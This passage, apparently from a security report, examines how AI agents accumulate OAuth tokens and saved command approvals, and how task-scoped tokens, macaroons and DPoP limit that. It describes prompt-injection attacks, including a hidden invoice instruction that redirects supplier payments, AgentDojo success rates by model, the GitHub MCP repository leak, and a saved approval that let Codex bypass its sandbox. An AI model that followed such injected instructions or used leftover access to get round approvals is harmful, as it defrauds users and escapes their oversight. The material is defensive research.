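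Jia and Peng's (2026) draft, *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, has an agent work out all the scopes a workflow needs and request them together, so that the user has to approve only once. They acknowledge that the agent will still have the permissions for step A during steps B and C, and will have all three sets when the workflow is finished, which they call residual privilege. To limit it, they recommend, but do not require, that the agent exchange its token for a narrower one after each step and revoke everything at the end. Both measures depend on the agent's own software to give up access that it could keep.

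### Saved approvals

Many coding agents ask the user before running a command, and some save the answer to avoid asking again. A saved approval is a grant even without a token. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of eight coding agents to work out how each stores these decisions. Four of them save rules that allow later commands, but some rules are much broader than others. Suppose a user approves "git status", which lists the changes in a programming project without altering anything.

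| Agent | What a saved approval matches | What approving "git status" could allow later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | The exact command | "git status" |
| Codex | The opening words of the command | Any command that begins with "git status" |
| Gemini CLI | The program that the command runs | Any git command, including one that publishes code |
| Goose | The name of the tool | Any command that goes through the same tool |

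The other four agents handle approvals differently. Cline and Continue rely on settings, OpenHands limits each approval to one conversation, and the rules Aider saves are refusals.

Each new saved approval either adds to what the agent can do without asking or changes nothing. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an action that an earlier approval covers doesn't lose that cover as more approvals arrive. (They also measured how quickly the coverage grows.)

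Saved approvals can become more dangerous even if their number stays the same. For example, a user may approve a command that runs a project's tests, and the agent may later run the same command after an attacker has altered the test files. The agent doesn't ask again because the command's text still matches the saved approval, but the command now does something different. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a loss of information, because the saved rule records the action but few of the circumstances that made it acceptable. In the formula, P(g) appears constant while its practical effect changes.

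### Tokens passed to sub-agents

An agent may start a sub-agent to handle part of a task and give it a token. Some designs narrow the token's permissions at this point. If the main agent instead passes on a copy of its own bearer token, the sub-agent gets every permission in it, and the copy can remain in the sub-agent's memory or logs after the work is done. Revoking the original also disables its copies if the service checks for revocation. But if the authorization server issued the sub-agent a separate token, someone has to know about that token and revoke it too.

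Sub-agents also make it less clear whose authority to count. Suppose the finance agent gives one sub-agent a token for changing bank details and another a token for releasing payments. Neither sub-agent can both redirect a payment and send it, but the main agent can have both done because it instructs them both. A company that wants to know what its finance agent can do should therefore combine the permissions of the main agent and all its sub-agents.

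### How quickly authority builds up

The number of live tokens depends on how often an agent gets one and how long each one lasts. If tokens arrive at a steady rate and nobody revokes them, then in the long run

live tokens = tokens issued per day × lifetime in days

This is an instance of Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory. An agent that does 40 tasks a day and gets one token for each would have these averages:

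| Token lifetime | Average number of live tokens |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.42 |
| 1 hour | 1.7 |
| 1 day | 40 |
| 30 days | 1,200 |
| 90 days | 3,600 |

With 90-day tokens, the number of live tokens rises by 40 a day until day 90, when tokens start to expire as fast as the agent gets new ones. The 15-minute figure is 40 × 15/1,440, where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day, and it assumes that the agent works around the clock. If the agent does all 40 tasks in an eight-hour day, it has an average of 1.25 live tokens during working hours. The 15-minute figure also assumes that the agent can't renew its tokens, so a 15-minute access token with a 90-day refresh token belongs in the bottom row.

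Thousands of tokens don't necessarily mean thousands of permissions, because many will cover the same ones. Suppose the company has 20 permissions in total, and each task needs one of them, chosen at random. The chance that a task does not need a particular permission is 19/20, or 0.95, so the chance that k tasks in a row all miss it is 0.95^k. The expected number of different permissions the agent has after k tasks is therefore

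20 × (1 − 0.95^k)

This gives 8.0 permissions after 10 tasks, 12.8 after 20, and 17.4 after 40. So by the end of its first day, the agent has most of the company's 20 permissions, and by the end of its second day it has 19.7, although its current task needs only one.

The calculation assumes that tasks are independent, all permissions are equally common, and nothing expires or is revoked. Real work is less even, so an agent that spends all morning on invoices will accumulate permissions more slowly. An agent whose tasks each need several permissions will accumulate them faster. With three different permissions per task, it would on average have nearly all 20 by the end of the first day.

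Uneven demand matters most for rare permissions, which are often the dangerous ones. Suppose one task in a thousand involves releasing a payment, which is about one every 25 days. With 90-day tokens, the chance that at least one of the last 3,600 tasks involved a payment is 1 − 0.999^3,600, or about 97%, so the agent could release payments almost all the time. With 15-minute tokens, it could do so for an average of 36 seconds a day.

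Limiting the number of tokens does little to limit the agent's authority in this example. If every task produced a separate refresh token, Google's limit of 100 would take effect on the third day and cut the eventual number from 3,600 to 100. But the latest 100 tokens would still cover an expected 19.9 of the 20 permissions. Under the MCP union rule, a client could hold the same authority in a single token, so an administrator who counted tokens would see nothing unusual.

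In the same model, requesting permissions incrementally makes little difference for an agent this busy unless it also gives them up. An agent that requests everything at the start has 20 permissions from the first minute. One that adds permissions as it needs them has a real advantage on the first day, when it holds fewer, but it still averages about 19.9 over the first 90 days.

### Why the combination is worse than its parts

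On Monday, the finance agent can read invoices. From Tuesday, it can also email suppliers, so a prompt injection could make it send one supplier's prices to another. From Wednesday, it can also change bank details. An instruction hidden in an invoice could now redirect a supplier's payments to a thief's account, but somebody else would still have to release the money and might notice the new account number. On Thursday, the agent gets permission to release payments, so it can change the account number and pay the thief in one run without anyone else's approval. It can also use Tuesday's permission to tell the real supplier that the payment will be late.

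None of the four approvals was unreasonable. The finance manager had a good reason for each one and may have checked it carefully. But the risk lies in the pair of permissions, and nobody approved the pair. (Separation-of-duty rules are meant to catch such pairs, but they work poorly for agents.)

Pairs build up quickly. Four permissions make 6 pairs, and 20 make 190. In the model with 20 equally common permissions, the chance that the agent has both halves of a given pair after 40 tasks is

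1 − 2(0.95^40) + 0.90^40 ≈ 0.76

After one day, the agent therefore has an average of about 144 of the 190 pairs, although each of its 40 approvals was for a single permission. Most of those pairs are probably harmless. But if just one pair is dangerous, the agent has a 76% chance of having both permissions by the end of the first day and 97% by the end of the second.

The usual approval screen makes a dangerous pair of permissions harder to notice. Denniss wrote that when a program asks for more scopes, authorization servers typically hide the ones the user has already granted, or at least mark them as approved. This spares the user from rereading them, but Denniss recognised that users may mistake the scopes on the screen for the complete list. On Thursday, the finance manager might see only a request to release payments, with no reminder that the agent can still change bank details. Showing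 the full list each time would help, but Jia and Peng warn that people may approve a long list of scopes without understanding what it allows.

The union is an upper limit on what an agent can do, and some agents can do less. On Thursday, the host program might still store Wednesday's token but not offer the model the tool for changing bank details. Santos-Grueiro similarly distinguishes permissions that a system could make available from those that the model can use at its next step. Hiding the tool reduces the authority of an agent that can act only through its listed tools, but a coding agent that can run any command may be able to find the stored token and send it to the supplier database directly.

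## How much old authority do deployed agents keep, and what harm has followed?

The finance agent's 20 equally common permissions are invented, so they show only how fast an agent's authority could grow. The closest to a real measurement is a September 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues of how quickly coding agents build up saved approvals. Security companies have also counted unexpired tokens and idle agents in other companies' systems, and several incidents since 2025 show what an attacker can do with an agent's access.

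A saved approval lets an agent take an action without asking the user again, while a token gives it access to an outside service. A coding agent with a saved approval for publishing code to GitHub still needs a valid GitHub token to do so, and a thief who copied the list of approvals couldn't use it to access GitHub. But both can outlast the task they were granted for, and an agent that still has both can repeat an old action without asking anyone.

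### How fast saved approvals build up

Zhang and colleagues compared the code of eight agents, tracing each decision to allow a command or ask first back to the user's answer that produced it. They checked their reading by changing one detail of a command at a time and seeing whether the agent asked again. They then measured how much authority built up in the four agents whose saved approvals let later commands through: Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode.

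The four also differ in where an approval applies. OpenCode applies it only within the project where it was given. Codex writes it to one file for all of a user's projects and does not record the project or the reason, so an approval from one project also works in the others.

The measurement used Terminal-Bench, a public set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands. The researchers gave each agent the approvals from h ordinary tasks, then looked at actions from other tasks. They called the result conditional history exposure:

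exposure(h) = Pr[ the agent acts without asking after h tasks | it would have asked with no earlier tasks ]

Exposure ranges from 0, where the agent still asks about everything it would have asked about at the start, to 1, where it no longer asks about any of it.

Goose reached 1.00 after one task, because one approval covers every command run through the same tool. Gemini CLI, which saves the name of the program, went from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two and 0.84 after 64. After 64 tasks, Codex had reached only 0.12 and OpenCode 0.11.

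The model with 20 equally common permissions would give 0.10 after two tasks and 0.96 after 64. Gemini CLI's value rose much faster at first and then more slowly, as one would expect if a few programs appear in almost every task and many others appear rarely.

The similar results for Codex and OpenCode are more surprising, because OpenCode requires the exact command while Codex checks only its opening words. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exposure depends on how much past and future work overlap as well as on the matching rule. Codex's rules can also be broader than they look. One rule in the study allows any command that begins with "python3", which covers every program written in that version of Python.

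These figures apply to users who save their approvals; someone who always chose "allow once" would accumulate no access. Goose's score also depends partly on the workload, since an agent that spent half its time on email would need at least one more approval. Still, people do seem to approve requests readily. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

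### Prompt injections that reuse old approvals

To test whether the extra exposure leads to harm, Zhang and colleagues used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a public set of prompt-injection tests in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office settings. In each case, the user makes an ordinary request, and the material contains a hidden instruction to take an unrelated, harmful action.

The researchers put a simple approval system around six language models rather than running commercial agents. It worked like Goose's, so once the user had approved an operation such as sending money, the model could repeat it with any recipient and amount. The system started with approvals from between 0 and 64 earlier tasks. The researchers fixed the list of earlier tasks without checking whether the approvals would help an attacker, so any overlap between the approvals and what an attack needed was accidental.

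With no earlier tasks, every attack failed. The table gives the results as the history grew.

| Model | Attempted the harmful action, after 64 tasks | Attack succeeded, after 1 task | After 8 tasks | After 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.6% | 7.2% | 21.3% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 5.3% | 17.5% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.2% | 4.2% | 13.6% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4% | 4.7% | 8.7% | 11.4% |
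| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The study splits each success rate into three factors:

success = (share of cases with an attempt) × (share of attempts that went ahead without asking) × (share of those that achieved the attacker's goal)

GPT-4.1's success rate is the share of cases in which it attempted harm, multiplied by the share of those attempts that were approved and the share of approved attempts that succeeded. This was 0.393 × 0.173 × 0.780 = 0.053 after one task and 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 = 0.279 after 64. Nearly all the increase came from approvals, since the model attempted harm only slightly more often and its approved attempts succeeded less often. Gemini's attempt rate fell from 90.3% with no history to 47.6% after 64 tasks, but its success rate still rose.

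Llama and Claude scored close to zero because they rarely followed the hidden instruction. At each history length, Claude attempted the harmful action in one of 508 cases and Llama in 13 to 19. After 64 tasks, the approval system allowed all of these attempts, so the old approvals were just as permissive for Claude as for Gemini. Llama also completed the harmful action in only two of 13 attempts. All the attacks used the same wording apart from the goal, so the low scores don't show how either model would respond to a more persuasive injection.

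The zero with no history needs some care too. The test blocked every action that lacked an approval, as if the user had refused each request. If real users approve most prompts, some of those attacks would succeed without any saved approvals, and the increase due to old ones would be smaller. (The 93% figure covers all prompts, most of them presumably harmless, so it doesn't tell us how often people approve a harmful one.)

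### Narrower approvals

The researchers then kept the 64-task history and changed how much each approval covered. These are the results for the four models with substantial success rates.

| What an earlier approval allows | Attack success |
|---|---|
| The same operation on anything | 11.4% to 35.1% |
| The same operation within a wider group, such as one email domain | 1.6% to 11.6% |
| The same operation on the same resource | 1.2% to 3.9% |
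| Nothing from earlier tasks | 0% |

Narrowing an approval to one resource removed most, but not all, of the danger. If the finance agent had permission on Wednesday to edit one supplier's bank details, an injection the following week could still make the agent change them again.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two designs that fit permissions to the current task. Progent, which writes a policy for each task, reduced attack success to 0.9% or less. A version of PAuth, which allows only the actions that the task justifies, reduced it to zero. That zero follows from the test design, because the harmful action in every case lies outside the user's task and PAuth blocks anything outside it. However, the user has to approve legitimate actions again in each new task, so a developer who runs the same tests 30 times a week would lose most of the convenience that saved approvals were meant to provide.

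### Tests on real agents

The last experiment used the actual approval systems of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose. The researchers prepared 55 cases from Terminal-Bench in which an approved command stayed the same but something it relied on had changed. They ran each case five times with the saved approvals and five times without. The saved approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. The increase was largest for Goose and small for Codex, the same order as in the exposure measurements.

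That average applies to cases chosen because they could go wrong. The researchers began with 90 tasks, found 133 possible combinations of a task and a change, and kept the 55 in which the change demonstrably had an effect. Two of the five kinds of change had only two cases each. A harmless marker file stood in for real harm, which proves that an attacker's code would have run but not what it could have done on a real machine.

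In a separate test of Codex, a saved approval also removed the protection of the sandbox, where Codex can run commands to restrict which files they change. When a command matched a saved rule, Codex used a mode that allowed a write the sandbox had rejected. A user who approves a command to avoid interruptions may not realise the approval has this effect.

None of these experiments measured tokens, but they support the general point that old permissions can make a prompt injection more damaging even if the model behaves no worse. That should hold for a supplier database that accepts Wednesday's token the following Monday. However, we can't simply apply the exposure figures to tokens. How quickly an agent's tokens come to cover its future work depends on the scopes that services offer and how long the tokens last, and we can learn little about either from Gemini CLI's figure of 0.84.

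### Tokens that never expire

Most evidence about tokens in ordinary companies comes from firms that sell products for managing them. BlueFlag Security, which sells security software for development teams, examined access to code repositories. Of the access tokens it measured, 99% had no expiry date, 84% allowed changes to code, and 47% had gone unused for more than 90 days without being revoked, according to *99% of repository access tokens never expire* (Pogorelec, 2026).

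If an agent gets 40 tokens a day and each lasts 90 days, the number of live tokens levels off at 3,600. If the tokens never expire, the number keeps rising until somebody starts revoking them.

BlueFlag's 99% covers repository tokens in general, including those for conventional scripts and build tools, so it does not measure AI agents specifically. Its figures for agents show how broad their access is. In six out of ten organisations with AI activity, agents used tokens that could copy every repository. Of the developer and service accounts that agents worked under, 68% had administrator permissions. The accounts may have accumulated those permissions over time or had them from the start.

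Some of BlueFlag's other numbers may mislead. It found eight non-human identities for every human developer, but it counted each access token as an identity, so a developer who creates eight tokens adds eight to the total. A token that has been idle for 90 days may still be needed for a job that runs twice a year. The companies it measured are also unlikely to be a random sample, and BlueFlag benefits if readers find the results alarming. I trust the expiry figure most, because checking whether a token has an expiry date takes little judgement.

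People are slow to revoke credentials even after a leak. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked passwords and keys, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that 64% of the valid secrets it found in 2022 were still not revoked in 2026. If owners revoked them at a steady rate, they revoked about 11% of the remaining secrets each year. At that rate, it would take more than six years to revoke half.

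Product design contributes to the problem. In *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, Okta, which sells login and identity software, reports that three in four plugins for Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security teams, can use an API key. An administrator sets up this key as a long-lived token in the service being connected. The figure does not measure how many customers use such keys, but a company can have short-lived access only where the plugin supports it.

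### Agents that nobody uses

Over 12 weeks, Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems, looking for ones that had stopped working but could still be started. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their credentials and connections. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, blames the fact that in most companies nobody is responsible for removing an agent's access when people stop using it.

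The 60-day limit is rather short, because an agent that prepares a quarterly report would count as dormant for about a month before each run, even though its owner still needs it. The share that had not run for 180 days, 44%, is a safer estimate of the share that people had abandoned.

A dormant agent can still do harm if someone can start it, and outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant ones through an unsigned webhook, a web address that runs the agent when it receives a message without checking who sent it. At these rates, a company with 1,000 enabled agents would have about 760 dormant ones, and a stranger who knew the addresses could start roughly 190 of them. Of all the agents, dormant or not, 19% had non-expiring keys or tokens written into their settings.

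This is the simplest form of residual authority, because the agent keeps its access after its whole job has ended. Deleting abandoned agents would fix much of what Arrakis found, but it would not fix the finance agent's problem, where an agent still in use has Tuesday's permissions on Thursday. Arrakis also has a clear commercial interest in its results, which describe its own customers and first appeared in a press release reproduced in Hackread's *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026).

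### The study of 447,000 workflows

Agent security researchers often cite a much larger academic study to show how common excess permissions are. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) analysed 447,238 workflows in 213,854 GitHub repositories. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test newly submitted code. The study found that 99.8% of the workflows had permission to change the repository as well as read it, although most workflows only need to read the code and publish the results.

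GitHub gave every workflow write access by default, and only about 900 of the 447,238 workflows had tighter permissions. GitLab, a competing service, did not give workflows write access to its own repositories by default. The 99.8% figure therefore measures how seldom developers change a default. It doesn't show that permissions accumulated, and these workflows were conventional scripts with no language model choosing their actions.

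These workflows also provide no evidence about long-lived tokens. GitHub creates a new token for each workflow job and cancels it when the job ends, so almost all the workflows had short-lived tokens with too much access. A company could similarly give its finance agent a new one-hour token for every task and still grant too much access if each token covered all four finance tools.

*Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) lists excess permissions in workflows among the weaknesses that attackers exploit to compromise software projects. An attacker who gets code into a workflow with write access can alter the project in the minutes that the workflow runs.

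### Incidents

It is hard to find a clear case in which a prompt injection made an agent misuse a permission left over from a finished task. The known incidents involve overly broad access, stolen credentials, or both. A token's lifetime affects how much harm results, but it was rarely the main cause of these incidents.

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs reported an attack on GitHub's MCP server that depended on how much the agent's token could access. A malicious instruction in a public repository could steer a user's agent into reading the user's private repositories and publishing what it found. The attack needed no stolen credentials because the agent's token covered every repository the user could reach. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a token restricted to reading the one repository in the user's request would have prevented the attack. A shorter token lifetime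 would have made no difference, since the agent read the instruction and leaked the data during a single task.

Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, can send email, book travel and buy things for its user. Security researcher Patrick Wardle found the September 2026 flaw in Muse, which meant that malware already running on a user's Mac could capture the token that controls the agent. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Wardle used a compromised session to get the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it. Meta fixed the Mac app within a day and stressed that an attacker would first need to be running software on the computer. Wardle replied that a trick message could persuade a user to paste in the necessary command. His demonstration is not evidence that criminals used the flaw.

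Zhang and colleagues cite Muse as an example of authority that remains usable too long, because the captured token gave access to whatever the user had already delegated to the agent. I think the token's breadth mattered more than its lifetime. A shorter lifetime would have helped if the malware had disappeared after taking one token, but malware that stayed on the Mac could probably have captured the replacement. A token limited to a single task would have helped in either case. If the user had only asked Muse to draft an email, the thief would have had no permission to locate the phone.

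Meta had protected the credentials for connected services better than the token for the agent itself. It keeps them in a separate cloud store, and a supervising program adds the real credential to a request only as the request leaves the agent's environment. Wardle's method did not break this protection, but a thief who controls an agent can use the connected services through it without seeing the credentials.

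Columbus also points out that a company may not know what access a Muse user has given the agent. Giving the agent an API key creates no OAuth grant, so a security team that monitors only OAuth grants will miss the key, and nobody is likely to revoke it when the work ends.

Of these incidents, the 2025 theft of OAuth tokens from Drift, a chat agent sold by Salesloft, had the largest effects. Drift talked to visitors on client companies' websites and needed access to those companies' Salesforce accounts, where many keep their sales and customer records. In August, attackers used the stolen tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies over about ten days, and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were valid, so the attackers didn't need to deceive the language model.

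The immediate cause was theft, but the tokens' broad permissions and long lifetime made the harm worse. The tokens allowed bulk copying of records, which a chat with one website visitor should never require, and they kept working until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them on 20 August. A token limited to looking up one visitor and adding one sales enquiry would have been nearly useless for copying a customer database. One-hour access tokens would have given much less protection if the thieves had also been able to steal and use the refresh tokens.

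In a similar theft, attackers took at least some of the OAuth tokens that Context.ai, an AI service, held on its servers for users of its Office Suite product. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth hoarding problem* (2026) describes how the service had collected working tokens for many people's main accounts, so that one break-in opened a way into every organisation that had authorised it. Arcade sells software that manages agents' access, and "hoarding" is its own word, but holding many tokens in one place is a weakness of services like this.

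Context.ai warned one customer in March 2026, but it learned that the theft was more extensive only after Vercel, a web-hosting company that was also affected, had investigated. This delay is the best argument for short token lifetimes in any of the incidents, because somebody has to discover a theft before they can revoke the right tokens, whereas tokens expire even if nobody has noticed. With one-hour tokens and no stored refresh tokens, the thieves would have lost their access long before Vercel finished investigating, though they could still have copied a great deal in the first hour.

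Some stolen credentials give attackers AI credits rather than customer data. In March 2026, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran agents on a personal cloud server and accidentally exposed an API key for one of METR's model accounts. Outsiders got in through a faulty login check in an app on the server, which the researcher had built with AI-generated code. The Stack's *How a vibe coded app let hackers use 600k worth of AI* reports that attackers used about $600,000 of credits before METR caught them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* explains that the model's developer had supplied the credits free, so the figure is their commercial value, not money METR lost.

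METR missed the activity partly because there was no bill, and partly because its staff were used to seeing odd errors from heavy testing. A key that expired at the end of the researcher's experiment would have cut off anyone who had copied it, but until then the thieves could have spent as fast as the account allowed. A spending limit on the key would have capped the loss however long the key lasted, without anyone having to decide when the task was over.

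## How does a short-lived token for a single task work?

A task-scoped token covers only the operations and resources one task needs, and it should stop working when the task ends. The finance agent's Wednesday task was to change one supplier's bank details, which takes a few minutes, yet its token let it edit every supplier's details for 90 days. A company with task-scoped tokens would issue a token limited to Wednesday's change and a new one for each later task.

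### From request to expiry

Suppose the supplier, number 417 in the database, writes to say that it has changed banks. The finance manager phones to confirm the new account number, then gives the job to the agent. The company's task system records the job as task 3108.

The agent's host program asks the authorization server for a token. The request lists the finance manager, the agent, the task, the supplier's record and the one operation the task needs. The host program should take these details from the task record, not from the language model, because a malicious invoice could cause the model to generate a request for any kind of access.

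The authorization server checks the request against the company's policy. The manager must have permission to edit bank details, the agent must have permission to act for the manager, and task 3108 must be open and concern supplier 417. If all three conditions are met, the server writes the details of the request into a token and signs it. The signature covers every field, so altering the supplier number or the expiry time would invalidate the token.

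The host program sends the token to the supplier database along with the new account number. The database checks the signature, audience and expiry time, as it would for any token. It also compares the requested operation and record with those in the token, and makes the change only if they match. The token expires at 9.15 and the database refuses any later request that uses it, so no administrator has to remember to remove the access.

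| Claim | 90-day token | Task-scoped token |
|---|---|---|
| User | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Agent | Finance agent | Finance agent |
| Task | None | Task 3108 |
| Operation | Edit bank details | Edit bank details |
| Resource | Every supplier's record | Supplier 417's record |
| Audience | Supplier database | Supplier database |
| Key the sender must have | None | The host program's private key |
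| Issued at | Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Wednesday, 9 a.m. |
| Expiry | 90 days later | Wednesday, 9.15 a.m. |

When the invoice with the white text arrives the following Monday, the agent no longer has a token that the supplier database will accept. It also never has Wednesday's and Thursday's permissions at the same time. But an injection that reaches the agent between 9 and 9.15 on Wednesday could still make it enter a thief's account number for supplier 417, and Thursday's legitimate payment would then go to the thief.

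The 15-minute lifetime is a guess about how long the task will take. If the agent finishes in four minutes, it keeps its access for the other 11 unless something ends the token early. If the database is slow, the token may expire before the change goes through. The arrangement also fails if the agent has a refresh token, which it could use to get a new access token at 9.15.

### Four OAuth extensions

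An ordinary OAuth scope can't express most of the right-hand column. Four later standards supply the missing parts, and each prevents a different kind of misuse.

The first problem is that scopes are too coarse. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), explain that a scope is enough for reading a user's profile, but not for transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their extension replaces the scope with a structured description of the requested access. It must include a type, such as "payment initiation", and can list the actions, the service's location, the kinds of data and an identifier for one resource. Designers can add their own fields, such as the amount, currency and recipient's account number in the standard's bank transfer example.

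The finance company could add the new account number to the token as a field. The token would then allow the agent to change supplier 417's details only to the number the manager confirmed by phone, so Wednesday morning's injection would fail too. This works only when somebody knows the right answer before the task starts, as with a bank change but not most research or programming.

A description with precise fields can still grant broad permission. If it lists reading and writing as actions, and contacts and photos as data, it covers all four combinations. A program that only needs to read contacts and write photos therefore has to send two separate descriptions.

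A second weakness is that any service receiving a bearer token gets a working copy of it. Someone who hacked a supplier database could use the agent's token to access the payment system. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, RFC 8707) has the program state which service it wants to use, so that the authorization server can make that service the token's audience. Any other service should then refuse the token. The standard permits several audiences but encourages programs to request one, because each audience of a shared token could use it at the others.

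Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) gives the example of a service that receives a user's token and needs to call a second service. The first service trades the user's token for a new one, which lasts 60 seconds, and sends that to the second service instead of the original. The finance agent's host program could use the same method to trade a token that carries the manager's broad access for the one used in task 3108.

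An exchange can also record who is acting. If the host program submits a token for the manager and another for the agent, the server can issue one that identifies the manager as the subject and the agent as the "actor". The database's log will then show that the agent made the change on the manager's behalf. Without the actor field, the agent impersonates the manager, as it would with a borrowed login.

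Exchanging a token does not normally cancel the old one. If a host program gets a narrow token but leaves the broad one in a file the agent can read, the exchange does little to limit the agent's access. Jones and colleagues also note that the exchange creates no tight link between the two tokens, so revoking the manager's original token may leave the exchanged ones working.

The last of the four standards, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP (RFC 9449), protects against the use of stolen tokens. The host program creates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. The host program then uses the private key to sign a new proof for every request. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies that the proof includes the type of request, the service's address, the time, a unique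 identifier and a fingerprint of the token. Someone who copies the token from a log can't use it because they can't produce this proof. With this protection, the tokens stolen from Drift would have been much less useful to the thieves, provided they didn't also get the private key.

DPoP does not protect against prompt injection, because a deceived agent still works through its own host program, which signs the harmful request like any other. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, where the new account number would be. Fett and colleagues also say that malicious code running inside the legitimate program can use its key, and they leave that threat to other defences. They still consider DPoP more practical than audience restrictions for stopping a service from reusing tokens elsewhere, because many organisations have found those restrictions too cumbersome.

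### Passing on a narrower token

An agent that delegates part of its task should pass on less access than it has. Security researchers call this attenuation. With token exchange, the agent has to ask the authorization server for each narrower token, because any edit to its own token would break the signature.

A macaroon is a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without asking anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed it for cloud services in *Macaroons* (2014). It contains an identifier and a list of conditions, called caveats, and ends with a code that proves no caveat has been removed.

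The code comes from HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can calculate the string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the key. Suppose the supplier database has a secret key K and gives the finance agent's host program a macaroon for all supplier records. The host program wants to pass a sub-agent only what task 3108 needs, so it adds three caveats:

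s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "supplier = 417")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = edit bank details")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time before Wednesday 9.15")

Each result is the key for the next line. The host program starts with s₀, calculates the rest, and gives the sub-agent the identifier, the three caveats and s₃. The sub-agent can use s₃ to add a fourth caveat, such as an earlier deadline. It can't remove the 9.15 deadline, because that would take s₂, which it doesn't have and can't calculate from s₃. Adding "time before next year" wouldn't extend the deadline either, because every caveat has to be true.

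When the sub-agent sends its request, the database repeats the calculation from K and checks that it gets the same final string. It then checks that the request satisfies each caveat. In one of the paper's examples, a forum service can read and write a range of data blocks at a storage service. The forum gives one user a macaroon that covers a single block, works only from one network address, and expires a week before the forum's own access does.

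This design avoids a problem with structured descriptions of access. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to tell whether one description is narrower than another, because services interpret the fields differently. For example, permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another. An authorization server therefore needs rules for each service to ensure that it allows only narrower tokens. Adding a caveat to a macaroon can never increase the access it allows, whatever the caveat means.

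Caveats can also require evidence from a third party. The host program could add one that makes the macaroon valid only with a fresh confirmation from the company's task system that task 3108 is still open. Birgisson and colleagues consider these third-party caveats their main innovation and suggest using them to check for revocation.

Only a service with the secret key can verify a macaroon. The supplier database can check its own macaroons, but an outside auditor without the key can't. By contrast, anyone can verify an ordinary signed token with the issuer's public key. Birgisson and colleagues admit that the only real advantages of macaroons over older public-key designs are that they are faster and easier to adopt.

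Attenuation also limits only the recipient. After the finance agent's host program passes on the narrow macaroon, it still has the broad one, which gives access to every supplier. A company that wants to stop the main agent from accumulating authority has to make the first token narrow as well.

### Expiry and revocation

A service can check a signed token quickly without contacting the issuer, but it then can't learn that the token was revoked, so the token usually works until it expires. Subramanian and Sengupta consider revocation extremely hard, or even impossible, for tokens that services verify entirely offline.

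The lifetime therefore limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. If theft is equally likely at any moment of a token's life, the thief has on average half the lifetime left, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute one.

Revocation helps if someone discovers the theft in time. Suppose the company revokes the token a time D after the theft, where D is no longer than L, and services learn of it at once. The thief's average period of use is then

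D − D²/2L

The second term accounts for tokens that would have expired before the company acted.

| Token lifetime | Nobody revokes it | Revoked 30 days after the theft | Revoked 1 day after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 25 days | Just under 24 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

For the short tokens, revocation after a day makes no difference because they have already expired.

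The assumption about theft probably understates the benefit of short-lived tokens. Many thieves find credentials in logs, backups or old configuration files. A 15-minute token copied from yesterday's log has expired, while most 90-day tokens in the same log still work. This advantage doesn't apply to malware that stays on the agent's machine, as in the Muse example.

Even in 7.5 minutes, a thief who can edit one supplier record every two seconds could change 225 records. With the token for task 3108, the thief could change only supplier 417's record, however many requests they sent.

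A company that also wants fast revocation has to give up some of the speed of offline checks. Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay is acceptable in most cases, because network access is available almost everywhere. They suggest three designs:

- The agent gets a new token every five minutes, and the issuer refuses to renew a revoked one.
- Each token refers to the one it came from, and the service checks the whole chain. Revoking one token disables everything below it, but longer chains take longer to check.
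- The issuer publishes a cryptographic summary of all valid tokens, called an accumulator, and each agent presents evidence that its token is included. The mathematics is complex to manage.

### The Agent Authorization Profile

Several recent designs combine these parts for AI agents. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) proposes a standard set of token fields for the agent, its task, its permitted actions and any limits on them, such as 50 searches an hour. Other fields can list actions that require human approval and record each agent or tool the access has passed through. A service must refuse any action that the token doesn't list by its exact name, so permission for "cms.create_draft" doesn't include "cms.publish".

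Cruz also recommends lifetimes according to risk.

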